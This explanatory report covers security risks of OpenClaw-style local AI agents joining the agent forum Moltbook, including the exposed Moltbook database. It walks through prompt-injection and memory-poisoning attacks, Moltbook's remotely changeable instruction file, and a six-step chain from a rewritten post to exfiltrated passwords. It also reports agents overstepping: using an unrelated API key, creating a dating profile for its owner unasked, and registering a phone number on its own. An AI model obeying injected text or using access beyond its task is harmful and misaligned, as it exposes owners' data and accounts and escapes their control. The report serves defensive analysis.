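# Security and permissions of AI agents that connect personal machines to external networks

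## What a locally run agent is and how it can be attacked

An AI agent is a program that lets a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) use tools, step by step, to reach a goal. A locally run agent does this on the computer of the person who installed it, its owner. The model usually runs on the servers of a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, but the actions it chooses take effect on the owner's machine, alongside the owner's files, passwords and accounts. Since late 2025, many people have installed such agents and connected them to email, chat apps and agent networks, which are third-party services where many owners' agents read and post, such as the forum Moltbook. Each connection lets more people send text to a model that can act on the owner's machine.

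OpenClaw, whose code is free and open, is the best-known program of this kind. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it as Warelay on November 24, 2025. He renamed it CLAWDIS, then Clawdbot, then Moltbot on January 27, 2026, following trademark complaints from Anthropic, and OpenClaw three days later. In February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, would look after the project. The foundation released version 2.0 on August 30, 2026. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, counted more than 360,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by May 2026, though stars are bookmarks and a poor measure of installations. They also counted over 100 publicly catalogued security flaws, 46 of them critical or of high severity.

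### The path of one message

Pirch and colleagues follow a harmless request through an OpenClaw-type agent, in which the owner asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. If the request comes over WhatsApp, WhatsApp is the channel, and the message goes first to the gateway. The gateway is the OpenClaw process that keeps the connections to the chat services open and, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, also holds the settings and credentials. It checks who is writing. On most chat channels, it answers an unknown sender with a short pairing code and ignores the message until the owner approves. A few workplace channels skip this step and trust every member of the workspace, according to OpenClaw's *Security*.

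If the gateway accepts the sender, it starts a run. The software gathers what the model should see: a base set of instructions, the owner's own rule files, descriptions of the available tools, the earlier conversation, and stored memories, which here might include the town where the owner lives. It sends all this to the model with the request. The model can only return text and cannot act on the machine itself. When that text is a tool call, which names a tool and the values to pass to it, the software on the owner's machine carries it out. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the software first checks that the values match the format the tool expects. This check does not stop a correctly formatted call that is unwise.

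Pirch and colleagues write the loop as a short algorithm. A list M starts with the assembled instructions and the incoming message. In each round, the software computes x = LLM(M), the model's next output given the whole list, and appends x to M. If x is a tool call, the software runs the tool and appends the result to M. For the forecast, the model might call a weather service in the first round, call a tool that writes the spreadsheet in the second, and tell the owner where the file is in the third. The loop stops when the model signals that it has finished, or after a maximum number of rounds. OpenClaw's default time limit for a single attempt is 48 hours, so a run can continue long after the owner has stopped watching.

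The gateway sends the final sentence back to WhatsApp. The tool calls and results before it may not appear there, depending on the channel and how much detail the owner has asked for. They do go into a transcript on the owner's disk, and OpenClaw's developers warn that any program with access to the transcript files can read them.

### Workspace files, skills and the heartbeat

Much of the first entry in M comes from plain text files in a folder called the workspace. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists one file for operating rules, one for character and tone, one about the owner, one with notes on tools, a dated log for each day and an optional file of long-term memories. OpenClaw copies the main ones into the model's instructions at the start of each session, so the model always receives them. The agent can also edit the files, as the research group Bau Lab stresses in *OpenClaw AI Agents*.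 The files guide the model but don't enforce anything. A rule against giving out passwords, for example, is only text, and Pirch and colleagues point out that later text can override it.

A skill teaches the agent a task through written instructions, often with code attached. The model reads the description and picks the tool calls itself, so the same skill can lead to different actions depending on the task, the model and whatever else is in the context. According to Pirch and colleagues, marketplaces offered more than a million skills by May 2026. A skill in the workspace overrides one of the same name that came with OpenClaw, which is a reason to follow the developers' advice to treat skill folders as trusted code.

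The heartbeat is a timer that wakes the agent without a message from anyone. Before a redesign in the second half of 2026, it started a full run every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins, and prompted the model to work through a checklist file in the workspace. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* confirms that the agent could rewrite this checklist if the owner asked. Newer versions use an ordinary scheduled job and no longer read the file, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, but the usual interval is still 30 minutes. With either design, the agent can read new text and act on it while the owner is asleep.

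### What the owner wants, what the model decides, what the software permits

What the owner wants, what the model does and what the software permits are easy to confuse. In the forecast example, the owner wants a spreadsheet. The model generates a series of tool calls, which may be sensible, clumsy or, if misleading text has influenced them, harmful. The software permits the same range of actions regardless of the request or the tool calls. If the agent may run any command, that range includes deleting family photographs, even though the owner only asked for a forecast.

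By default, an OpenClaw agent can run commands on the owner's machine without asking for approval, and OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes this as intentional. The operating system does little to limit the agent, because it controls access to files by checking which user account a program runs under, and the agent runs under the owner's. The agent therefore has the owner's access to documents, the browser's saved logins, and the keys that OpenClaw stores on disk for the model provider and the chat accounts. The check is the same whether a command originated with the owner, the model or a stranger's email. Owners can reduce this access with a separate user account, a separate machine or a sandbox (an enclosure that limits what the agent can reach), but the sandbox is off by default.

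An agent's vulnerability to attack seems to depend at least as much on the software around the model as on the model itself. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, ran 205 attack cases against OpenClaw and five products based on it. In OpenClaw, attempts to get data out succeeded in 20% of cases with the model Kimi K2.5 and in none with GPT-5.4 mini. With Kimi K2.5 as the model in both programs, attempts to spread to other machines on the network succeeded in 8% of cases under OpenClaw and in 67% under KimiClaw, a service that Kimi's maker built on OpenClaw. The cases fall into 13 categories, averaging about 16 each, so a single case can shift a rate by several points. This could explain much of the gap between the models, but not the gap between the programs.

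OpenClaw's developers rank the defenses similarly. They say the owner should first decide who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and rely on the model last, because they assume someone will manage to manipulate the model. But the agent can run commands without asking by default, which is hard to reconcile with limiting where it can act.

### Why a model confuses data with orders

Prompt injection is text from someone other than the owner that the model treats as an instruction. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls that he coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on websites in which the attacker types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the database the command and the visitor's input separately, so the input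 can never become part of the command. A language model has no separate input for commands. The owner's request, the rules from the workspace and the text of a web page all end up in M, which the model continues as one sequence.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a post on this difference in December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. Its author, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, explained that a model only predicts the next piece of text and that it may never be possible to rule out prompt injection completely.

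Developers try to mark the boundary between instructions and data within the text itself. OpenClaw wraps web pages, emails and attachments in markers that label them as untrusted, and it removes strings that some models would take for the start of a new speaker's turn. Providers train models to give real instructions priority over text in the data that only looks like an instruction. These measures make attacks fail more often, and OpenClaw's developers advise owners to use the strongest recent models for this reason. But the labels are also text, and the model may not follow them. The same developers write that prompt injection "is not solved". Willison criticizes products that advertise stopping 95% of attacks. He writes that 95% is a failing grade in web security, and an attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways.

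Allowing only the owner to message the agent also helps less than one might expect. The request for a forecast was genuine, but the weather service's answer also went into M, so whoever controls that answer can send text to the model.

The NCSC prefers to compare prompt injection with another old problem, the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program into using authority that they lack themselves. For example, an office print service that can read every file might print the payroll for a clerk who isn't allowed to open it, because the service checks only its own rights. The usual remedy is to make the service check the clerk's rights. An agent with its owner's access is in the same position as the print service when it reads a request in a stranger's email. But the remedy requires knowing on whose behalf each action happens, and a tool call doesn't carry that information, because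 the model produces it from the whole of M. The NCSC calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", and the security news site The Record reports its view that the traditional fixes do not work for language models.

Pirch and colleagues also distrust the model but are more hopeful about the software around it. They would treat the model as an untrusted party whose actions other software has to check, as an operating system treats a user who may fall for a phishing email. They also argue that developers could give each tool call a fresh context with only the data it needs, and label every piece of text with its origin. All four agents they examined, including OpenClaw, put the results of every tool into one shared context instead of giving each call its own.

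OpenClaw's developers draw a different practical conclusion from the same premise. They usually close a report without action if the researcher has shown that a message can mislead the model but has found no way around a login, a permission or a sandbox. This is consistent, since they never promised that the model would resist such messages. It leaves the owner to choose permissions under which a misled model can do little damage.

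### The lethal trifecta, and memory

As a rule of thumb, Willison says an agent is vulnerable to data theft through prompt injection if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

An assistant that manages email can read a private inbox, receives messages from anyone who knows the address, and can send mail. In Willison's example, an attacker emails the assistant, claiming that the owner wants password-reset messages forwarded to an outside address and then deleted. If the model follows these instructions, the attacker can take over the owner's other accounts, and the messages that might have warned the owner are gone. If the assistant couldn't send anything out, the same email would get the attacker no data.

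Willison notes that companies with this vulnerability in their own products mostly fixed it by blocking the route for sending data out. They could do so because they controlled which tools worked together. The owner of a local agent combines the tools themselves, so no vendor can block that route for them. It is also hard to block, because any request to a web address, even one that only loads an image, can carry stolen data. The rule covers only theft. An attacker's message can make an agent delete files even if the agent has no access to private data and no way to send data out.

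*OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that lasting memory adds a fourth element. A planted instruction would otherwise have to work in the session that reads it, but an agent with memory can store innocent-looking text that takes effect a week later. The attacker can also split an instruction across several messages, none of them suspicious alone. This is plausible in OpenClaw because the model receives stored memories alongside the owner's rules. Palo Alto Networks also objects that OpenClaw stores memories from web pages, skills and the owner in the same way, with no levels of trust and no expiry.

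The company, which sells security products, described scenarios here and reported no test. Memory also differs from the other three elements because the email attack works without it, whereas the theft fails if any of Willison's three is missing. Memory gives the attacker time and makes it harder to trace the damage to the message that caused it.

### Five sources of harm

Harm to the owner of a connected agent can come from five sources, and they start out with very different access.

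- Other participants are the people and agents who can write where the agent reads: a contact, a member of a group chat, anyone who posts on an agent network. All they have is text. In OpenClaw, though, everyone whose messages the agent accepts can steer every tool the agent has.
- The network's operator runs the service to which the agent connects. It influences what the agent reads there and may keep the tokens, secret strings with which the agent proves its identity. An operator can do harm through carelessness as well as on purpose.
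- Suppliers of add-ons write skills and other extensions, which owners install themselves and which then work with the agent's access. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, cite a count by the technology company Cisco in which 26% of about 31,000 public skills had at least one vulnerability. Most such flaws need not be deliberate.
- Outsiders on the internet have no place on any of the agent's channels. They can search for gateways that accept connections from anywhere. They can also wait for the owner to open a malicious web page: the firm Oasis Security reported that such a page could take over a local OpenClaw agent during ordinary browsing, as Wang, Ba and colleagues relate.
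- The agent's own mistakes need no attacker. In early 2026 a computer science student told his OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to join platforms for agents. He later discovered that it had made him a profile on a dating site, MoltMatch, and was screening possible matches.

A threat model, which states what needs protection and from whom, rarely covers all five. Pirch and colleagues consider attackers who work through messages, skills, files and websites. They leave out attacks on the web page owners use to manage the agent, which is one way outsiders can get in. OpenClaw's pairing codes keep unknown participants from messaging the agent directly but don't protect against a bad skill. By default, its gateway accepts connections only from the same machine, which helps keep outsiders out but doesn't affect what a participant writes in a chat the agent already reads.

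## Joining Moltbook from a home computer: what access the connection needs

Moltbook is a Reddit-style discussion forum. Its rules allow only AI agents to post, comment and vote, while people may watch. The technologist Matt Schlicht launched it on January 28, 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI's latest Pandora's box*). Two days later, its home page listed 32,912 agents, 3,130 posts and 22,046 comments. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw.

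People can only watch on Moltbook's web pages. The Decoder reported that agents do everything through the site's programming interface, a set of web addresses that accept requests in a fixed format. An agent has to learn which requests to send, and Moltbook provides those instructions in a skill.

### The procedure at launch

Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, describes how an agent joined and quotes parts of the instruction file. The procedure had four steps:

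1. The owner copies a line from Moltbook's home page and sends it to the agent in their usual chat. The line asks the agent to read a file on Moltbook's site and follow the instructions in it.
2. The agent fetches the file, which contains commands for the owner's machine. They download four files into the agent's skill folder: the main instructions, a file for the regular visits, a file about messaging and a description of the package.
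3. The agent registers an account and receives a token. From then on, Moltbook treats any request that carries this token as coming from that agent.
4. The agent sends the owner a claim link, and the owner posts publicly on X to confirm that the agent is theirs.

The claim links the agent's account to an X account. It doesn't show that an AI runs the agent's account, and it doesn't change what the agent may do on the home computer. Fortune (2026) reported that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered agents, roughly 88 each, and no check that could tell an AI from a simple script. Some people also seem to have posed as agents when posting, according to *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026). By June 6, 2026, Moltbook's counter showed 206,839 human-verified agents among 2,895,874 registered ones, about 7%.

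The token is a different kind of weak point because Moltbook kept the tokens in a database. Within days of the launch, researchers found that outsiders could read the database.

The instruction file also has the agent add an entry to its heartbeat checklist so that it returns to Moltbook without being asked. Accounts differ on how often it does so. Schlicht said about every 30 minutes, the entry Willison quotes gives four hours or more, and the ADM+S research centre wrote "every few hours". Two intervals are probably involved. The heartbeat's 30-minute default, which OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) already listed twelve days before the launch, only sets how often the agent wakes. Each time it wakes, the model reads the checklist, compares the time with its note of the last visit, and goes to Moltbook only if at least four hours have passed. An agent on a machine that is always on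 would therefore wake 48 times a day and visit Moltbook up to six times. The software enforces the 30-minute interval, but the four-hour interval is an instruction in a text file that the model has to apply.

### Instructions that the site can change

On each visit, the agent downloads the file for regular visits again and follows the instructions in it. Willison calls this a "fetch and follow instructions from the internet every four hours" mechanism. He adds that owners had better hope the site's operator never turns on them and nobody breaks into the site.

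The installation saved a copy of this file on the owner's machine, but the checklist points to the version on the site, which may change after the owner reads it. A change would reach an agent within about four and a half hours if its machine stayed on, and the owner wouldn't have to approve it. If the checklist had pointed to the saved copy, an owner could have read it once and known what the agent would be told on every visit.

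Moltbook's operator, any staff member who can edit the file, and anyone who takes over the web server or domain name could give the agent instructions through the file without breaking into the home computer. Their task would also be easier than that of someone sending a malicious email, which has to pass for an order from the owner, because the owner has already told the agent to follow whatever the file contains. Labeling web content as untrusted doesn't help much, because an agent that ignored everything under the label couldn't use Moltbook as intended. A strong model would probably refuse an openly destructive instruction, but it would have more trouble with a modest one that could pass for routine forum business, such as a request to list the other services the agent is connected to.

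The site could change the timing in the same way. The agent can edit its own checklist, so a new version of the file could have the agent schedule visits every half hour.

Because agents fetch their instructions on each visit, Moltbook can announce changes without asking thousands of owners to update by hand, which is practical for a new site that changes quickly. In February 2026, for example, it began to require agents to solve a short puzzle before posting, which was meant to keep humans out. Many ordinary programs also update themselves, but a well-made updater first checks the developer's cryptographic signature, so that someone who controls only the web server can't send out a false update. The commands that Willison quotes download the files without any such check. In January, OpenClaw was already advising owners to install an exact version of each plugin, an add-on that runs inside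 the gateway, and to inspect its code before switching it on. An owner can't do that with a file that the agent fetches again on every visit.

Control of the file can also pass to someone else. Meta bought Moltbook on March 10, 2026. Any agent still using the launch checklist that day went on fetching instructions from a site now owned by Meta, although the agent's owner had made no new decision.

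Willison was describing a possibility, not an incident. If someone did make harmful changes to the file, the effect would depend on what else was in the model's context. Heartbeats ran in the agent's main session, where OpenClaw by default also collected the owner's direct messages from all channels, so Moltbook's instructions and the owner's private conversations were in the same context. Later versions let the owner start each heartbeat in a fresh session. OpenClaw's developers recommend this mainly to save money. By their figures, it cuts the text sent to the model by at least 95%, because the earlier conversation is left out.

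The owner was also unlikely to notice a change. By design, if nothing needs attention during a heartbeat, the model answers with a fixed code and OpenClaw discards the reply. An owner who sees nothing in the chat can't tell whether the agent found nothing to do or spent ten minutes on Moltbook, and would have to check the transcript on disk to find out. Outsiders could download the file from the server at intervals and compare versions, which would catch a change made for everyone but not one that the server sent only to selected visitors.

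### What posting needs and what the agent holds

A program that only posts to a forum needs little access. It has to send requests to one site, keep one token, and store a few notes on when it last visited and what it wrote.

By default, an OpenClaw agent had the same access to files and the command line as its owner. *Agents Unleashed* describes how owners could also connect email, calendars and almost any other online service, and let the agent spend money. The table separates the access that came with an ordinary installation without a sandbox from the access that owners could add.

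| | Needed to post on Moltbook | Held in an ordinary installation | Held if the owner connected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Outgoing requests to one site | Requests to any address | Other devices, such as a phone or a second computer |
| Files | Space for a few notes | Everything the owner's user account can open or change | Documents in cloud storage |
| Command line | None, if a small program sends the requests | Any command the owner could run | Commands on a paired Mac |
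| Secrets | One Moltbook token | The key for the model provider, the login for the chat channel, and other keys saved on the disk | Tokens for each further service |
| Browser | None | A browser with a separate profile | The owner's own browser, with its open logins |
| Messages | Posts and comments on Moltbook | The owner's chats with the agent and their transcripts | Email, calendar, and messages to other people |
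| Money | None | None | Shopping and payment accounts |

An attacker who misused only the access in the first column could at worst publish embarrassing posts in the agent's name. The agent already had the rest of its access before it joined Moltbook, but joining let the site's operator and everyone whose posts the agent reads influence how it used that access. The risk from the connection comes from combining access with outside influence, so an owner can reduce it by letting fewer people write to the agent or by giving the agent less access.

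By default, the agent uses a separate browser profile, which limits its access only partly. This keeps the agent from browsing bank or mail accounts the owner is logged in to, but doesn't stop it from reading the owner's profile on the disk.

Moltbook's instructions relied on the command line, even though posting doesn't require it. According to Willison, the file had the agent run commands to install the skill, register, read, post and comment. OpenClaw's security page of January 25, 2026, three days before Moltbook opened, recommends a sandbox and no file or command tools for an agent that the public can reach. An owner who had followed that advice could not have joined Moltbook by the published procedure, because the agent couldn't have run the commands. A small posting tool would have done the same job with far less access. It could have kept the token inside the tool, accepted only the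 text of a post, and sent that text only to Moltbook.

Agents sometimes use access that nobody gave them for the task at hand. Willison describes one that received a voice message it couldn't understand. It converted the recording, found an OpenAI key that was on the machine for some other purpose, and used it to transcribe the message. Another agent posted on Moltbook that its owner had connected an Android phone, and that the agent could now wake the phone, open apps, tap and type from a server elsewhere on the internet. Posts on Moltbook are weak evidence of what happened, though this one came with a setup guide that Willison found useful. If the post is accurate, an agent that regularly read text from strangers also had full control of its owner's phone.

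Many owners tried to limit the damage an agent could do by giving it its own computer. Mac Minis sold out as hobbyists bought them for this purpose, according to *Agents Unleashed*. This keeps family photographs and tax returns out of the agent's reach. Willison objects that the same people still connected the agent to their private email, which left much of the risk in place. A separate computer helps more if the accounts on it are also new. For instance, OpenClaw's developers suggest giving the agent its own phone number.

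Limiting the agent's network access to Moltbook would give only limited protection against data theft. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* applies Willison's lethal trifecta to these agents. Moltbook alone provides two of the three elements, because it exposes the agent to strangers' text and gives it a place to publish what it knows. An agent that could reach no other site could still post its owner's address there. *Viral AI, Invisible Risks*, from the security company Trend Micro, points out that an agent that remembers its owner's habits and past conversations could also pass them on to other agents, including malicious ones. The risk of theft therefore depends more on which files, secrets and messages the agent can read than on how many sites it can visit.

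### The MoltMatch profile

The access an agent holds also determines what it can do by mistake. Jack Luo, the student whose agent signed him up for a dating site in early 2026, is a 21-year-old startup founder in California. *Hot bots* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, gives his account. Luo had told the agent to join Moltbook and other platforms to explore what it could do. The platforms it joined included MoltMatch, where agents look for partners for their owners. The company Nectar AI built this version of the site after other programmers had started one under the same name.

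The agent wrote a profile that praised Luo as someone who would build you a custom AI tool and then take you on a midnight ride to see the city lights. Luo told AFP that he was looking for love, but that the profile didn't show who he was. He had no matches by the time of the report.

Luo had installed the agent without tight limits, which gave it the technical ability to open accounts on websites. He had also told it to join Moltbook and other platforms to try out its abilities. "Other platforms" literally includes MoltMatch, so the agent arguably did what he said. But a Moltbook account belongs to the agent, which posts under its own name, while on MoltMatch the agent presents its owner to strangers as someone who wants a partner. Nobody had asked Luo about that. Given what he told AFP, he might well have agreed, but he would have wanted to write the profile differently.

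OpenClaw could not tell these two cases apart, because both consist of requests to a website. Several simple measures would have prevented the profile. Luo could have allowed the agent to contact only Moltbook. The agent's software could have required his approval before opening any new account. MoltMatch could have shown him the profile before publishing it. Luo noticed only when the agent was already choosing among candidates.

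The AI researcher David Krueger told AFP that when an agent misbehaves, it's hard to say whether its design was bad or its user told it to misbehave. Luo's case falls between the two, since his instruction was too broad and the agent interpreted it generously. The agent's transcript might show whether the idea of joining MoltMatch came from the model, a post on Moltbook, or the dating site's instructions for agents. Each would call for a different remedy.

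AFP also found a MoltMatch profile that used a woman's photographs without her permission. "June Wu", the site's third most wanted profile with nine matches, showed June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia. Chong had no AI agent, didn't use dating apps and wanted the profile taken down. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought that a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account with Chong's pictures. If so, a human impersonated her, and the case shows a weakness in using an X account as proof of identity, as Moltbook's claim step does. The link shows who controls the account but doesn't verify that the photographs are of that person. Chun noted that MoltMatch only lets agents swipe, match, message and tip, but those limits didn't protect Chong because the profile itself caused the harm.

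An agent that can open accounts can also extend its own access. *Agents Unleashed* describes a user whose agent woke him with a phone call. He said it had registered a phone number on its own, connected itself to a voice service and waited until morning to call. A list of the agent's accounts made on the day of installation would not include a phone number it registered a week later.

### Whether owners chose this knowingly

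A defender of OpenClaw can argue that owners chose all of this. They install the program, decide which accounts to connect, send the agent to Moltbook and claim it in public. Before the launch, OpenClaw's developers wrote that no setup is perfectly secure and told owners to start with the smallest access that works and widen it later. In a talk summarized in AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*, Steinberger argued that every powerful agent involves a trade-off between usefulness and risk, and that users need to understand what authority theirs has. ADM+S Centre also stresses that such tools are still limited by their permissions and by rules that people set.

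Trend Micro's researchers partly agree. They don't think OpenClaw created new kinds of risk, but they say it differs from commercial assistants because owners can grant it any permission without an enforced check. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, by comparison, asks for confirmation before it sends an email and refuses bank transfers. Many people presumably picked OpenClaw because it lacked such limits. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* quotes users who praised it as "AI with hands", so they almost certainly knew that it acts on their files.

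But a user can know that an agent can act without knowing who can direct it, and the developers' own warnings count against the defense. IBTimes UK's *AI Agents Are Autonomously Building Their Own Social Network* reports that a leading maintainer of the project, who goes by Shadow, wrote on the chat service Discord that OpenClaw is "far too dangerous" for anyone who can't understand how to run a command line. Shadow would have little reason to write this unless such people were installing it. Even someone comfortable with a command line may not realize that a forum can rewrite the agent's instructions every four hours.

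The procedure for joining Moltbook went against the developers' advice. On their January page, they tell owners to treat links and pasted instructions as hostile by default, but joining began with pasting a link and an instruction to follow it. A later version of the page, from OpenClaw, lists almost exactly this kind of request as a red flag. Some owners may have read the warning and decided that Moltbook was worth the risk. Others may never have seen it, so they would not have knowingly accepted that risk.

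Steinberger's talk also contains a stricter rule, that a personal agent should accept instructions only from its owner. An agent on Moltbook keeps this rule when it follows instructions that were on the site the day its owner joined, because the owner could have read them before telling the agent to follow the site. That reasoning doesn't cover instructions that the operator writes a month later. An owner can agree to be bound by unknown future instructions, as people do when they hire a lawyer or give someone power of attorney, but they normally do so only with a person they have reason to trust, and for a limited purpose. Moltbook had more than 30,000 agents when it was two days old, so their owners had had little time to learn whether they could trust its operator.

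We don't know how many owners lacked the knowledge to choose. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes three obstacles. Some people don't understand the risk, some understand it but don't know what to change, and some know what to change but can't do it. This is plausible, and it means a warning alone would help only with the first. The paper's argument rests largely on earlier research, including a 1999 study of security software whose designers assumed expert users. It doesn't establish how common each obstacle is among people who run OpenClaw.

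Willison's post suggests that knowing the risks may not be enough either. He had written about the dangers of such assistants since 2023, and in January 2026 he said he had not been brave enough to install OpenClaw. Yet he found it hard to ignore the value people were getting from it. He expected them to take increasing risks until something terrible happened, because each risk that causes no harm makes the next one seem normal. If he is right, some owners understood the settings well enough and kept them anyway, and clearer warnings would do little to change their minds.

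## The exposed Moltbook database

Owners who joined Moltbook had to trust its operator with their agents' tokens and with the posts the agents would read. During the site's first days, Moltbook's database was open, so anyone on the internet could read the tokens and change the posts. The security firm Wiz reported the problem on January 31, 2026, and worked with Moltbook's team to close the database within about three hours. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* gives the fullest account.

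### A public key and a missing rule

Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a service that runs databases for websites and lets visitors' browsers query them directly. The browser uses a public key, which Supabase expects developers to put in the website's code, where any visitor can find it. The key does little more than identify the project. Row-level security, a set of rules that the database checks for each row of a table, determines what a visitor can see or change. For example, a rule might let owners read only the row about their own agent. With such rules, a stranger who sends a request with the public key gets an empty answer or an error.

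Moltbook's database had no working access rules on its tables, so the public API key gave everyone administrator access. Wiz's researchers found the key within minutes in code that every visitor's browser loads. They queried the database for a few rows about agents and received the agents' tokens.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher in Australia, independently found the same fault, and 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* made it public on January 31. O'Reilly said two short database commands would have protected the tokens.

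Schlicht had said publicly that he didn't write a single line of Moltbook's code and that AI built the site from his plan. Wiz's cofounder Ami Luttwak called the flaw a classic byproduct of this way of working, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). O'Reilly said new developers like Supabase because they can set it up through a graphical interface without running database commands, and the missing protection would have taken two such commands. AI-written code probably made the mistake more likely, but O'Reilly had also told 404 Media, when discussing other flaws he found around OpenClaw, that misconfigured logins are as old as the web and that experienced developers overlook them too.

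### What was open, and for how long

Wiz counted about 4.75 million exposed records. They included:

- The tokens of about 1.5 million agents, with the codes that owners use to claim them.
- About 35,000 email addresses. Reuters put the number of owners' addresses at more than 6,000. Another 29,631 belonged to people who had signed up for early access to a product for developers, which accounts for the total.
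- 4,060 private conversations between agents, stored without encryption. In some of them, agents had sent each other keys to outside services such as OpenAI.

Wiz's timeline shows that the repair took several rounds.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| January 31, 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook's maintainer on X |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports the open table of agents |
| 23:29 | Moltbook closes the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
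| February 1, 00:13 | Moltbook closes private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that outsiders can still change posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks the changes |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, including the early-access sign-ups |
| 01:00 | Moltbook closes the remaining tables |

Moltbook responded quickly, but it closed the tables in groups as Wiz found them, so outsiders could still rewrite posts for 75 minutes after the tokens were no longer accessible. Refusing all access by default and allowing only what the site needed would have closed everything at once.

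O'Reilly had contacted Schlicht about a different flaw and offered help. By O'Reilly's account, Schlicht replied that he would "give everything to AI" and asked him to send whatever he had. A day passed without another answer, and in that time O'Reilly came across the open database. The agents' owners could do nothing to speed this up. Even if they had set up their own machines carefully, the safety of their agents' accounts depended on how quickly Schlicht answered his messages.

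### Reading, impersonating and rewriting

The open database allowed three kinds of harm, and closing it ended only one of them.

An outsider who read the private conversations could copy the keys in them. Anyone with a copied OpenAI key can run up charges on the owner's OpenAI account, which is separate from Moltbook, until the owner cancels the key. Before cancelling it, the owner has to find out that the agent sent the key to another agent.

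A copied token let its holder post and send messages as the agent. 404 Media confirmed this by changing O'Reilly's Moltbook account with his permission. O'Reilly gave the example of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher with 1.9 million followers on X. An impostor could have used his agent's token to publish a cryptocurrency scam that seemed to come from Karpathy. But the token works only on Moltbook, so it does not let anyone log in to the owner's computer or send commands to the gateway there.

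Copied tokens still worked after Moltbook closed the database, so Moltbook had to replace them all. BeyondMachines' *Researcher Reports that AI Social Network Moltbook Leaks All AI Agent Authentication* advised owners to change their agent's token "if that feature becomes available", which suggests that owners couldn't do it themselves. VKTR's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"* reports that the site went offline and reset every token. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the site was down for about 44 hours, until February 3, and that owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand.

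The dates are doubtful, however. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.3 million Moltbook posts, reports a spike in activity around February 1 and 2, when the site was supposedly offline. The anonymous site AI Hackers (2026) had found no official account of the incident by February 3. Moltbook probably reset the tokens, but it's unclear how long the stolen ones stayed valid.

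The third harm was that outsiders could rewrite posts. Wiz replaced the title and text of a live post with a harmless test notice. The researchers could not restore the original because Moltbook had by then blocked changes, and the site's team deleted the post a few hours later.

### From a rewritten post to a home computer

Wiz considers the ability to change posts far more dangerous than the leak, because agents read the posts and may act on them. An attack on owners' machines could have gone as follows:

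1. The attacker picks a popular post and replaces part of its text with an instruction. The post keeps its author's name, its votes and its place on the site.
2. Agents wake on their timers, visit Moltbook and download the post.
3. On each machine, the software adds the post to the text that the model receives, alongside the owner's rules.
4. The model treats the attacker's text as an instruction and returns a tool call, for example to open a file of passwords.
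5. The software carries out the call with the owner's access and gives the result to the model.
6. The model returns a second call that sends the passwords out, perhaps as a comment on Moltbook.

The first step saves the attacker a good deal of work because a rewritten post already has upvotes from many agents. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) points out that Moltbook shows posts according to the upvotes that agents give them. A new malicious post would therefore need upvotes from many agents before others saw it.

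Wiz demonstrated only the first step, that an outsider could change a post. The agents do the second and third steps in normal use. The fourth is uncertain and seems to depend heavily on the model, as it did in the tests by Wang, Gao and colleagues. An owner could have prevented the fifth by running the agent in a sandbox or removing its command line and file tools.

Such an instruction could realistically have reached thousands or tens of thousands of agents, which is still a large number of home computers to reach by editing one post. *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) put the potential number in the millions, which is too high. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted a little over 15,000 agents that posted or commented on a given day in early February, though others may have read without writing.

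### Signs of misuse

Neither Wiz nor 404 Media reports that anyone other than the researchers and journalists used the open database, but misuse would have been hard to detect. An intruder would have sent the same kind of request as an ordinary browser, and a post made with a stolen token looks like any other post by that agent. 404 Media concluded that nobody can know how many posts from those days came from an AI.

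Some Moltbook accounts had hard-to-explain amounts of karma, a running score based on votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the agent with the most karma, about 235,000, had written only four posts. No post in their data had more than 7,858 upvotes, so four posts could have earned at most about 31,000, and comments rarely received any upvotes. The researchers conclude that the karma came from outside normal participation. Someone may have written the number directly into the database, or fake accounts may have cast votes that Moltbook later deleted. Either would be evidence of cheating for status, not of an attack on the agents' owners.

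Moltbook was best placed to look for intruders, by searching its records of database requests for reads and edits from unknown addresses. An owner could expose an impostor by comparing the agent's transcript with the posts under the agent's name. The transcript would also contain any rewritten post the agent had read, but the owner would have to know what to look for.

Digital signatures would have made rewriting posts much harder. If each agent had signed its posts with a secret key kept only on its own machine, other agents' software could have checked the signature and rejected any text changed in the database. Moltbook's tokens couldn't provide this protection because the site kept a copy of every one.

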